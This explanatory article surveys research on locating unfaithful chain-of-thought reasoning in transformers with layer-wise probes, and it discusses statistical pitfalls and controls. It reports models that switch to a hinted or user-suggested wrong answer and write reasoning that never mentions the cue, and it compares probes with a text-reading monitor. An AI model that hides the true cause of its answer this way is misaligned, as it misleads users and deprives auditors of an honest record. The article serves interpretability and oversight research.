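# Where in a Transformer Unfaithful Reasoning Can Be Found: Evidence by Layer

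## Faithful and post-hoc reasoning, and where in a transformer to look

A large language model often writes several sentences of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. This tends to improve accuracy on problems that take several steps. People who audit models read the chain of thought because it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but sometimes the model reaches the answer by another route and writes reasoning that fits it. Since about 2025, researchers have looked for the difference between these two cases inside the network, layer by layer, mostly in open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

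*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model made by Meta. The model first answered a multiple-choice algebra problem with E, which was wrong. When the same problem was asked with a sentence in which the user tentatively suggested B, the correct option, the model wrote a coherent derivation that ended at B and never mentioned the suggestion. A reader who saw only the second response would have no reason to doubt that its steps led to its answer.

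Angdembay and colleagues claim only that the sampled answer differed when the hint was present and that the text did not mention the hint. They treat it as an inference that the model started from B and reasoned backwards. The model may have been able to solve the problem without the hint. The researchers sampled each response with some randomness, and when they gave Llama such "failed" problems once more, with no hint, it solved 59% of them. It failed both of two further attempts on only a quarter of the problems. For any single problem, then, the change from a wrong answer to the hinted one may be partly due to chance.

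Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, removed chance from the model's answers by using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. In their example, Qwen-3-8B answered A to a science question, but switched to B when a tag in the prompt marked B as correct. Its reasoning defended B and did not mention the tag. A second model, GPT-5-nano, was given the whole exchange and classified the answer as not due to the hint.

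### What "unfaithful" can mean

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier definition, under which reasoning is faithful when it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Post-hoc rationalisation is written reasoning that justifies an answer determined by something else. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), faithfulness requires that the individual steps bear on the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the reasoning, and that the text disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. The paper also includes sound logic as a less strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

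People who discuss cases like the Llama example often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that the answer was fixed early, that the text omits a cause of the answer, and that the text had no effect on the answer.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where a model settles on its answer before writing its reasoning, and calls such an answer "pre-committed". Lanham and colleagues say explicitly that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. A model that can answer an easy question at once may still write out the considerations that produced the answer.

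Reasoning can omit a cause of the answer and still help produce that answer. For example, a hint may bias one step in the middle of a derivation, and the later steps may carry that bias through to the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took responses that had switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and applied a different test that replaces the reasoning with filler. Some of these responses passed as faithful on this test.

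Written reasoning has no causal effect on the answer if changing the text leaves the answer the same. For example, a model may still give the right answer after a researcher plants a mistake in its reasoning. Cox and colleagues point out that this is perhaps the behaviour one would want, but that it is still unfaithful because the written steps lead to a different answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case without a planted mistake, in which a model writes that a hypotenuse is 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value, 13, in a sum without mentioning the change.

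The Llama example is evidence of an omission under this classification. It does not show when the answer became fixed or whether the derivation contributed to it.

### What behavioural tests found

Early evidence came from changing prompts and texts and observing how models' answers changed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues biased prompts in ways a reader could easily overlook, such as always putting the correct option in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the bias but never mentioned it in their explanations, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Newer reasoning models still fail to mention some hints they are given. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1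 about 39%.

While those experiments concern omission, Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning text affects the answer. Using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks, they sampled 100 chains of thought per question, cut each chain after every sentence, and asked for an answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with the full text, the text did not change the answer. Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the two sets of ARC school science questions and on OpenBookQA, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. When they instead inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, the tasks ranked in almost the same order.

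How much the model's answers depended on its chain of thought had little to do with how much the chain of thought improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that the model merely uses the extra tokens for hidden computation. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, so results from 8-billion-parameter models may not hold for much larger ones.

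All of this work edited either the prompt or the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first version 2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked whether the problem also arises on ordinary questions. They built 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be Yes and the other No, and collected ten responses to each question.

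Their main example is Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it compared hemispheres and correctly answered No in 198 of 200 runs. With the places swapped, it incorrectly answered No in 126 of 200 runs, often on the grounds that "south of" has no clear meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that the model is biased towards No and produces reasoning to fit that answer.

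A pair counted as unfaithful only under strict conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards Yes or No across that whole group of questions, and the question it got wrong had to be the one whose correct answer went against the lean. The rates varied widely between models:

| Model | Pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
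| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking budget | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures can't be used to judge current systems. The lowest rates in the table also need some caution. A human check found that about 2% of the filtered questions were still ambiguous, which could in principle account for every flagged pair in the models with those rates, but not for a rate of 13%. When the researchers drew 100 responses per question for the eight most faithful models, about 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

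### What these tests leave open

Arcuschin and colleagues say they measure *behavioural* faithfulness, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness of the internal computation. They also say they have not settled the direction of causality. Swapping the two names might change which facts the model retrieves, and the model might then reason faithfully from those facts to the wrong answer. Some of their data is evidence against this explanation. Among models with at least 30 flagged pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed a change of argument with no change in the facts. Retrieval could still explain the other pairs.

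Cutting the text has a different weakness. A model that can solve a problem without its chain of thought will give the same answer after the cut, whether or not it relied on the text the first time. Angdembay and colleagues checked a step-removal score against human judgements in FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of labelled chains of thought. The score tended to rank the unfaithful ones as *more* faithful. Its AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.349, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

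More basically, behavioural tests examine only inputs and outputs, which carry no information about location. Such a test can establish that a hint changed an answer, but not at what depth in the network the hint took effect, or whether it acted through the written reasoning or bypassed it.

### The residual stream and its two coordinates

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings information into a token position from that position and the ones before it. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at a single position without looking at any other. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the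 running total is the residual stream. Leaving out normalisation steps, the update at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$ is

$$\tilde{r}^{\,\ell,i} = r^{\,\ell-1,i} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\left(r^{\,\ell-1,1},\dots,r^{\,\ell-1,i}\right)$$

$$r^{\,\ell,i} = \tilde{r}^{\,\ell,i} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\left(\tilde{r}^{\,\ell,i}\right)$$

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

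Because layers add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. Finding information at layer 20 therefore does not show that layer 20 computed it.

The formula also shows how a hint can reach an answer. Within one pass, information moves up through the layers and, by attention, from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from the top layer can get back to the first layer only through a token that the model writes, which enters as new input. Written reasoning therefore lets the model use an intermediate result as the starting point for more computation. But attention at the answer position can also draw on the hint directly, bypassing the reasoning in between. In the Llama example, both routes were available, and we can't tell from the wording of the derivation which one mattered.

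Locating unfaithful reasoning in a transformer requires both a layer and a token position. Mirtaheri and Belkin index their data this way, with a vector for every layer at position 0, before the model has written any reasoning, and at each later token up to the end. A result at layer 17 is hard to interpret without the token position, because just before the reasoning the residual stream can hold only what the model has drawn from the prompt, while at the end it can also hold the content of the finished text, including the answer.

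Arcuschin and colleagues ran an early search across both layers and token positions. They trained probes, small predictors that read a model's activations, to estimate how strongly Llama-3.3-70B leans towards Yes on a given type of question. They tried layers 20 to 80 at 11 token positions in the prompt. The best probe, at a colon token in layer 44, explained about two thirds of the variation on question types held out of its training, so some trace of the lean is present before the reasoning starts. That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because it is the best of many combinations and comes from a single random seed. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads, and the paper proposes pushing activations along the probes' directions as the next step.

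### Where the labels come from

A probe needs examples labelled as faithful or post-hoc. Researchers have obtained these from rationalisation with three different origins, and what the label means depends on the origin.

In *instructed* rationalisation, the prompt supplies the answer and asks for a convincing argument that leads to it. Angdembay and colleagues compare such texts with the same model's own correct solutions to problems from the same sets, and remove the instruction before they read the activations. The prompt certainly asks for rationalisation, but it is less certain that the model rationalises, because a model that has just seen the answer may still solve the problem properly. Unrequested rationalisation may also differ internally from the requested kind studied here.

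Researchers identify *hint-induced* rationalisation by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response motivated if the model switches to the hinted answer, resistant if it keeps its original answer against the hint, and aligned if it would have given the hinted answer anyway. Motivated and aligned responses both end in the hinted answer, so the final answer alone cannot distinguish them. Angdembay and colleagues draw their faithful examples from problems the model solved unaided and their hint-induced ones from problems it had failed, so a probe could partly be detecting problem difficulty. In both designs, the label records that the answer changed with the hint and that the text did not mention it, but not when the answer became fixed.

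*Naturally occurring* rationalisation, which involves no hint and no request, is the kind an auditor would most like to detect and the hardest to label. Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions between paired questions, measured over 20 responses, but these do not identify which individual response was unfaithful. In FaithCoT-Bench, people judge each chain of thought separately. However, the annotators worked from the text, and Angdembay and colleagues think it plausible that they could also see whether the answer was correct. If so, a probe trained on their labels may partly learn to detect correctness.

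## How a probe assigns information to a layer

Researchers first label a set of traces, each a recorded chain of thought with its final answer, as faithful or post-hoc. They can then test whether the model's activations differ between the two groups, usually with a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls a probing classifier. To study depth, they train a separate probe on each layer's activations and compare the probes' scores.

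In their hint experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Angdembay and colleagues had 185 traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and 428 in which it had solved the problem unaided. They ran every trace through the model and recorded one vector per layer at the token that marks the end of the model's turn, because attention at that position can draw on the whole trace. This gave them a table for each layer, with 613 rows (one per trace) and 4,096 columns. They could then fit a classifier to most of the rows in each table and score it on the rest. Plotting those scores against the layer number gives the depth profile.

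Scoring on held-out rows is essential because, when the data has more columns than rows, a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones. Angdembay and colleagues also compressed each vector to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. This makes overfitting less likely, but it can discard information about a label if the model encodes it along a direction of low variance.

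Most of the studies report AUROC because accuracy would be misleading when the classes differ this much in size. A classifier that labeled all 613 traces faithful would have 70% accuracy but an AUROC of 0.5.

Other researchers choose different tokens and layers to probe. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox and colleagues read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the model starts to reason. Mirtaheri and Belkin probe only the first three layers, the last three, and ten roughly evenly spaced layers, so their profiles can only peak at one of those layers.

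### Fitting the classifier

The simplest probe needs only two averages. Let $x_i^{(\ell)}$ be the residual stream of trace $i$ at layer $\ell$ and the chosen token, and let $D_c$ be the set of training traces in class $c$. The probe's direction $w^{(\ell)}$ is the difference between the class means:

$$\mu_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c} x_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad w^{(\ell)} = \mu_1^{(\ell)} - \mu_0^{(\ell)}$$

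Cox and colleagues scored a new trace by the cosine similarity between its activation and this direction. Their two classes were the model's eventual answers, yes and no. They shuffled which answer appeared as option A and labelled each trace by whether its answer meant yes or no, so a probe could not succeed by detecting the letter.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights that best separate the classes. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give the version most researchers use. They first standardise each dimension, subtracting its mean over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. The probe then turns the standardised vector $\tilde{h}_i$ into a probability,

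$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top \tilde{h}_i + b)}}$$

and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or 0 according to the label. The last term penalises large weights, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the probe less able to fit accidents of the training set.

A logistic probe and the difference between class means can give quite different directions at the same layer. The probe may put weight on a dimension only because it helps to cancel noise in another. Across 150 probes, Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the learned weights with a vector almost identical to the difference between the class means. The median cosine similarity was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction. A probe can therefore classify well without its weights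 pointing from one class towards the other, so the difference between the means may work better for pushing activations between classes.

Mirtaheri and Belkin use a non-linear probe, the Recursive Feature Machine, which predicts the label of a new activation from the labels of nearby training activations. At first, differences in all directions count equally towards the distance. After fitting, the algorithm measures how much the prediction changes as an activation moves in each direction, averages this over the training data, and redefines distance so that more influential directions count for more. It then refits the predictor with the new distance. They repeat this ten times. The method mostly beat a linear probe on their data, most clearly before the reasoning began, although linear probes did better on Llama at the end of the reasoning.

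### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Suppose that a model's activations contain no information about the label at all. Each layer's AUROC will then scatter around 0.5 by chance, and a researcher who reports only the highest of them will report a number above 0.5. How far above depends on the size of the sample. With $n_1$ positive and $n_2$ negative traces and no signal, the standard error of a single AUROC is

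$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_2}}$$

For 26 post-hoc and 137 faithful traces, this standard deviation is $\sqrt{164 / 42744}$, or about 0.062. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B were independent and none carried any signal, the best layer would therefore average about $0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.062 \approx 0.63$. With 250 traces in each class, it would average about 0.55.

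Real layers are far from independent, because each layer's vector is the previous one plus an update. Probes on neighbouring layers therefore tend to be right or wrong by chance on the same examples. If all 32 layers were identical, choosing among them would add nothing and the expected score would be 0.5, so the true inflation lies between zero and the value for independent layers. Researchers who also search over token positions are more likely to find a high score by chance.

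Estimates of this bias vary widely. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the peak over 12 layers with the accuracy at layers chosen on separate data, and reports gaps of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of brain recordings, reports that choosing the layer on test data raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of its 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because of this choice. Brain recordings differ greatly from chains of thought, but choosing the layer on test data inflates the peak in the same way for both, and small samples of labelled traces are more prone to this bias.

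Chance affects the position of the peak as well as its height. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probes three language models for three concepts. AUROC varies little from three eighths of the depth upwards, and the best layer beats the one the researchers used by at most 0.006, with overlapping 95% intervals in every case. Angdembay and colleagues warn that their depth profiles are so flat that a different sample of the same size could easily put the peak elsewhere.

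### Correcting for the choice of layer

A permutation test can account for the search over layers if it repeats the search. Angdembay and colleagues shuffle the labels, compute the AUROC at every layer with the same shuffled labels, and keep the maximum. They repeat this $B$ times and compare the results with the maximum $T^{\text{obs}}$ that they obtained with the real labels:

$$T = \max_{\ell}\, \mathrm{AUROC}_\ell, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T^{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

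The test uses the same shuffled labels for every layer, so it preserves the correlation between layers without estimating it. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The class sizes of 26 and 137 in the example above come from one of their comparisons, between post-hoc and faithful traces that both end in correct answers. Llama's best layer in that comparison had a cross-validated AUROC of 0.759, but the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.19. The test used a more conservative version of the statistic, with a maximum of 0.679. Even so, the result illustrates that a high peak can be weak evidence when one class has only 26 members.

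Nested selection estimates how well the probe would do on new traces. The researcher sets aside one part of the data, chooses the layer by cross-validation within the rest, and then scores that layer on the part set aside. Repeating this with different parts gives an average score that the choice of layer has not inflated. The same rule applies to any other setting, such as the penalty $\alpha$, which Mehrafarin and Konstas choose this way. A researcher can also avoid the choice by fixing a layer in advance, and Mirtaheri and Belkin report their main detection results at the last layer for all three models.

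By contrast, Cox and colleagues report the test AUROC of the best layer. Any inflation from picking the best layer matters less here than it would in a small study, because they tested on 500 examples per task and most of their scores exceed 0.9, far above what selection from noise alone would produce.

A significant permutation test is evidence that some layer carries a signal, and a good nested score shows that the whole procedure, including its choice of layer, works on new data. Neither correction shows that the peak lies at a particular layer. Both results can hold even if layers 9, 22 and 30 are selected in separate rounds of nested selection, which would leave the location unknown. To claim that layer 17 is better than layer 25, a researcher would need to compare the two layers on the same resampled traces and show that the difference persists.

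A layer chosen on one kind of data may also work poorly on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data, so the evaluation sets don't influence the choice. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) used validation data to select layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two lie-detection probes, and those layers separated the classes weakly or not at all on most other evaluations. The validation data may have contained a shallow difference between the classes that the other sets lacked.

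### Baselines and controls

A real difference between two sets of traces may be unrelated to faithfulness. Post-hoc traces might be shorter, sound more confident, or come from harder questions, and a probe that detects any of these differences will score above chance. To check for this, researchers try to predict the same labels from less information.

A surface-feature baseline uses countable properties of the text, such as its length. A text-only baseline passes the trace through a separate language model and fits a classifier to the output, which shows how well the label can be predicted without access to the original model's activations. Angdembay and colleagues used RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model than Llama. They also trained a question-only probe on Llama's activations before any reasoning was present. Such a probe can exploit any difference in difficulty between solved and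 failed problems. On Llama's hint set it scored 0.646, compared with 0.752 for the probe on full traces, so only the difference between the two scores could come from the reasoning itself.

Wording can also determine where a profile peaks. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained probes for bias on two small language models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. The paper's explanation is that particular marker words revealed the bias and that information about words is strongest in early layers. An early peak for post-hoc reasoning would likewise be a reason to suspect that the probe is detecting particular words. On an easy version of the paper's task, AUROC was close to 1 at every depth, so the depth profile gave almost no information about location.

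Control tasks test whether the probe is learning the label on its own, with little help from the way the model organises its activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) used part-of-speech tagging as the real task. For the control, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word the same random label everywhere it appeared, so a probe could only solve the task by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was barely better at the real task but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's real-task and control scores its selectivity.

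Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model with recurrent layers instead of transformer layers. Its first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read off, which helps a probe memorise. So a ranking of layers by accuracy may partly reflect how easily a probe can memorise from each one.

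*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because their ideal solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters, which makes them quite unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a model with random weights and found that control accuracy dropped substantially, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Subtracting it therefore removes some information about the representation along with the probe's own ability.

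In a chain of thought, a token's position is often the obvious thing for a probe to memorise. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied activations from a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by estimating how far along the chain each one was. To measure this effect, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which left position as the only usable clue. At layer 29 of Llama, probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged 0.552, compared with 0.836 for probes trained on the real labels, so position explains very little of the higher score.

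It also helps to compare the trained network with an untrained copy. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, one of the intermediate peaks survived the correction for layer choice but was just as clear with random weights, so the paper attributes it to the architecture rather than to learning.

The training and test sets must also contain different questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin make one hinted prompt for every answer option, so four or five traces share each question and much of their content. If these traces were split between the training and test sets, a probe could predict labels in the test set from which label tended to go with each question in training. They prevent this by drawing the questions from separate pools, typically 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. When several activations come from one trace, they must likewise all go in the same set, because neighbouring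 tokens have very similar vectors.

### Reading a peak

If a profile passes all these checks and peaks at layer 20, a classifier can decode the label most easily there, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) treats this ease of decoding as what probes measure. It doesn't follow that the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse its word predictions got. How well a probe could decode a property was not correlated with how much the model depended on it. Evidence of use has to come from changing the activations, by steering them along a direction or by patching in activations from another run.

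The layer where a probe performs best is not necessarily where the information originated, because the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote. The probe's AUROC depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class, and later layers can change either. If the probe's outputs are normally distributed within each class and the class means are one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is about 0.76. If later layers keep the same distance between the means but add unrelated content that doubles the spread, the AUROC falls to about 0.64, even though no layer has removed any information.

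A rise in the probe's score is similarly hard to interpret. The layer may have computed something new, amplified what was already there, or turned a non-linear encoding into one a linear probe can use. The layer where the score first clearly exceeds its baselines is usually more informative than the peak, because some of the information must be present by then, though it may have been present earlier in a form the probe missed.

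Linear probes also depend on the direction in which information is encoded. If the model rotates the information from one set of dimensions into another, a probe trained on one layer or kind of trace may score at chance on another, even though the information is still present. A new probe trained on each layer can adapt to the rotation. Angdembay and colleagues give rotated encodings, small samples and label errors as reasons why a failed transfer between two kinds of unfaithful reasoning does not prove that the model represents them differently.

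### Recorded and re-encoded activations

The information a probe can find also depends on the run that produced its activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin take the residual stream as the model generates its answer to the hinted prompt. Angdembay and colleagues store the finished text and later feed it back through the model, which is called re-encoding. Re-encoding by itself makes little difference, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The same token sequence and the same weights therefore produce the same vectors, apart from rounding.

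Angdembay and colleagues remove the hint before probing because only their post-hoc traces came from prompts with a hint. If the hint stayed in the context, a probe could separate the classes perfectly by detecting it. Mirtaheri and Belkin can leave the hint in when they compare motivated with aligned responses, since both kinds come from hinted prompts.

During generation, the activation vector at the end of the trace depends on the question, the hint and the written reasoning, but after re-encoding without the hint it depends only on the question and the reasoning. Anything the probe then detects must come from the model's processing of that text, so a sufficiently good outside reader could in principle detect it too. Angdembay and colleagues accept that a stronger text model than RoBERTa might narrow the gap between their probes and their text baseline.

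In re-encoded traces, a peak in the depth profile shows the layer where the model's activations on the finished text best separate the classes. The hint may have influenced the answer at quite different layers while the model was generating that text. If a model wrote the same derivation word for word with and without a hint, the two re-encoded traces would have identical activations at every layer, so no probe could tell them apart.

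## Probes on reasoning that follows an unmentioned hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin recorded activations while the model wrote its response, with the hint still in the prompt, so they could probe for signs of the hint at any point, including before the model had written any reasoning. They tested Qwen-3-8B in its thinking mode, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU (academic subjects), AQuA (algebra), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once per option with a hint pointing to that option.

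The hints came in three types. A sycophancy hint attributed the answer to an expert. A metadata hint put the answer inside an XML tag labelled as the correct choice. A consistency hint inserted an earlier reply, apparently the model's own, that named an answer, followed by a user request to explain the reasoning. This last type comes close to instructed rationalisation. It produced the largest share of motivated responses, in which the model switches to the hinted option, and metadata hints produced the smallest. The models kept their original answers most often on AQuA and gave a much higher share of motivated responses on CommonsenseQA. Gemma, the smallest of the three models, switched more often than the other two.

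Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded responses that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata" to limit the data to unmentioned hints. They used GPT-5-nano to check a subset and found few mentions that the filter had missed. They did not filter responses to consistency hints, because a prefilled reply has no obvious keyword to search for. Some of those responses may therefore mention the earlier answer.

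They trained probes to predict three different things, and the results are easy to confuse:

| What the probe predicts | When | Layer reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the hint pointed to | End of reasoning | Qwen 20, Llama 28, Gemma 34 | Accuracy above 86% for Qwen and Gemma, lower for Llama |
| Whether the hint changed the answer (motivated or aligned) | End of reasoning | Last | AUROC higher than a GPT-5-nano monitor's |
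| Whether the hint will change the answer (motivated, or else aligned or resistant) | Before reasoning | Last | AUROC 0.65 to 0.82 |

### Recovering the hinted option

Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes still identified the hinted option with high accuracy when the model did not follow the hint, so the activations must contain information about the hint as well as the answer. High accuracy on motivated and aligned responses would not show this, because both end in the hinted option. A probe could therefore do much better than guessing (20% or 25%, depending on the number of options) by detecting the model's final answer.

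Each model's best layer is the one with the highest accuracy averaged over all datasets and hint types. For Qwen-3-8B, which has 36 layers, this is a little past the middle. Llama's is seven eighths of the way up, and Gemma's is the last layer. The averaging makes it unlikely that chance inflated the accuracies much. The positions are less precise, because the probes covered only about every fourth layer outside the first and last three. These are the layers where a probe can best decode which option the hint named, but the computation that determines whether the model follows the hint may happen elsewhere.

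In one example, Qwen on MMLU with a sycophancy hint, Mirtaheri and Belkin also measured how well probes recovered the hinted option at different points in the reasoning. In roughly layers 16 to 24, probe accuracy was very high at the start, fell towards chance in the middle, and rose again near the end. At layer 20, accuracy was 0.99 at the start and 0.95 at the end, compared with 0.25 for chance. They suggest that the model "re-engages with the hinted choice as it approaches its final answer".

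The high accuracy at the start isn't surprising, because the model has just processed a prompt that names the option. The dip doesn't show that the model stopped using the hint. Attention can retrieve the hint from the prompt's token positions later, so the residual stream at a token in the middle of a sentence need not carry it. The choice of positions may also exaggerate the dip. Tokens were sampled at fixed fractions of each trace's length, so the first and last tokens occupy similar places in every trace, while the token halfway through could be a number, a comma or any word. It is harder to train one probe on such a mixture. Since the example covers one model, one dataset and one type of hint, we don't know how general the U-shape is.

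### Detecting whether the hint changed the answer

At the end of the reasoning, the probe has to separate motivated responses from aligned ones, where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. Mirtaheri and Belkin compared it with a monitor, the small OpenAI model GPT-5-nano, which read the whole exchange and a description of the hint and scored from 0 to 1 how likely the hint was to have determined the answer. The probe's AUROC was well above the monitor's for Qwen and Gemma and slightly above it for Llama.

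The probe had a considerable advantage over the monitor because it was trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled questions with the same model, dataset and type of hint, while the monitor received only instructions. The result shows that the activations contain usable information about the hint's effect. A stronger monitor, or one trained on the same examples, might find more of that information in the text.

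It's also unclear what the probe detects. Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly without a hint. Of the four hinted prompts made from that question, only the one whose hint points to the correct option can give an aligned response. If the model follows any of the other three hints, its response counts as motivated. For questions the model can answer, telling motivated from aligned responses therefore amounts to telling wrong options from right ones. A probe could succeed by detecting that the model is defending an option it would otherwise consider false, or just that the option is false, without detecting anything specific to rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin acknowledge that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. Training and scoring the probe only on hints that point to wrong options could test whether it relies on that difference.

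The AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82 for probes that predict motivated responses before any reasoning are averages over datasets or over hint types, so individual combinations may fall outside that range. These probes must distinguish motivated responses from both aligned and resistant ones, because the model hasn't yet given an answer that would reveal resistance. Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a version on only motivated and aligned responses to compare it with the GPT-5-nano monitor. This version did about as well as the monitor, even though the monitor could read the finished reasoning.

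One proposal is that the model may commit to the hinted answer early and then write a justification for it. The probe's success is consistent with this, but the probe would also succeed if the model were merely unsure of the answer. An unsure model is presumably more likely to be swayed by a hint while it reasons, so a probe that detected uncertainty could predict the switch to the hinted answer before the model had committed to it.

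All of these detection results come from the last layer, so they can't show where in the network the signal arises. A last-layer probe applied before the reasoning starts may also partly detect which opening words the model is about to write. Mirtaheri and Belkin report AUROC by layer in an appendix, averaged over datasets and hint types. It rises with depth in all three models, both before and after the reasoning. Qwen's probes for whether the hint changed the answer therefore have no mid-depth peak, although its probes for which option was hinted have one at layer 20.

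### Sentences that change the answer

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the point in the written reasoning at which a model comes to agree with a user's wrong suggestion. The data consisted of five-turn conversations in which the user gives some personal background, asks a school science question from ARC and proposes a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time without such pressure. For each sentence $s_k$, the model then wrote 20 continuations from the text just before the sentence and 20 from the text that included it. If $A$ is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, the sentence's importance is

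$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = A(s_{1:k-1}) - A(s_{1:k})$$

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowers the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points.

In one example, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village and suggests that tidal waves are among the events typical of plate boundaries. The model initially gives the correct option, earthquakes and volcanoes, a higher probability than the user's suggestion. In its fifth sentence it refers to the village, and the suggested answer becomes more probable, with the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct and suggested answers falling from +5.4 to −2.4. In general, anchors used the word "user" ten times as often as the sentences that committed the model to a correct answer. Many of these traces therefore mention the social cue, unlike Mirtaheri and Belkin's filtered traces.

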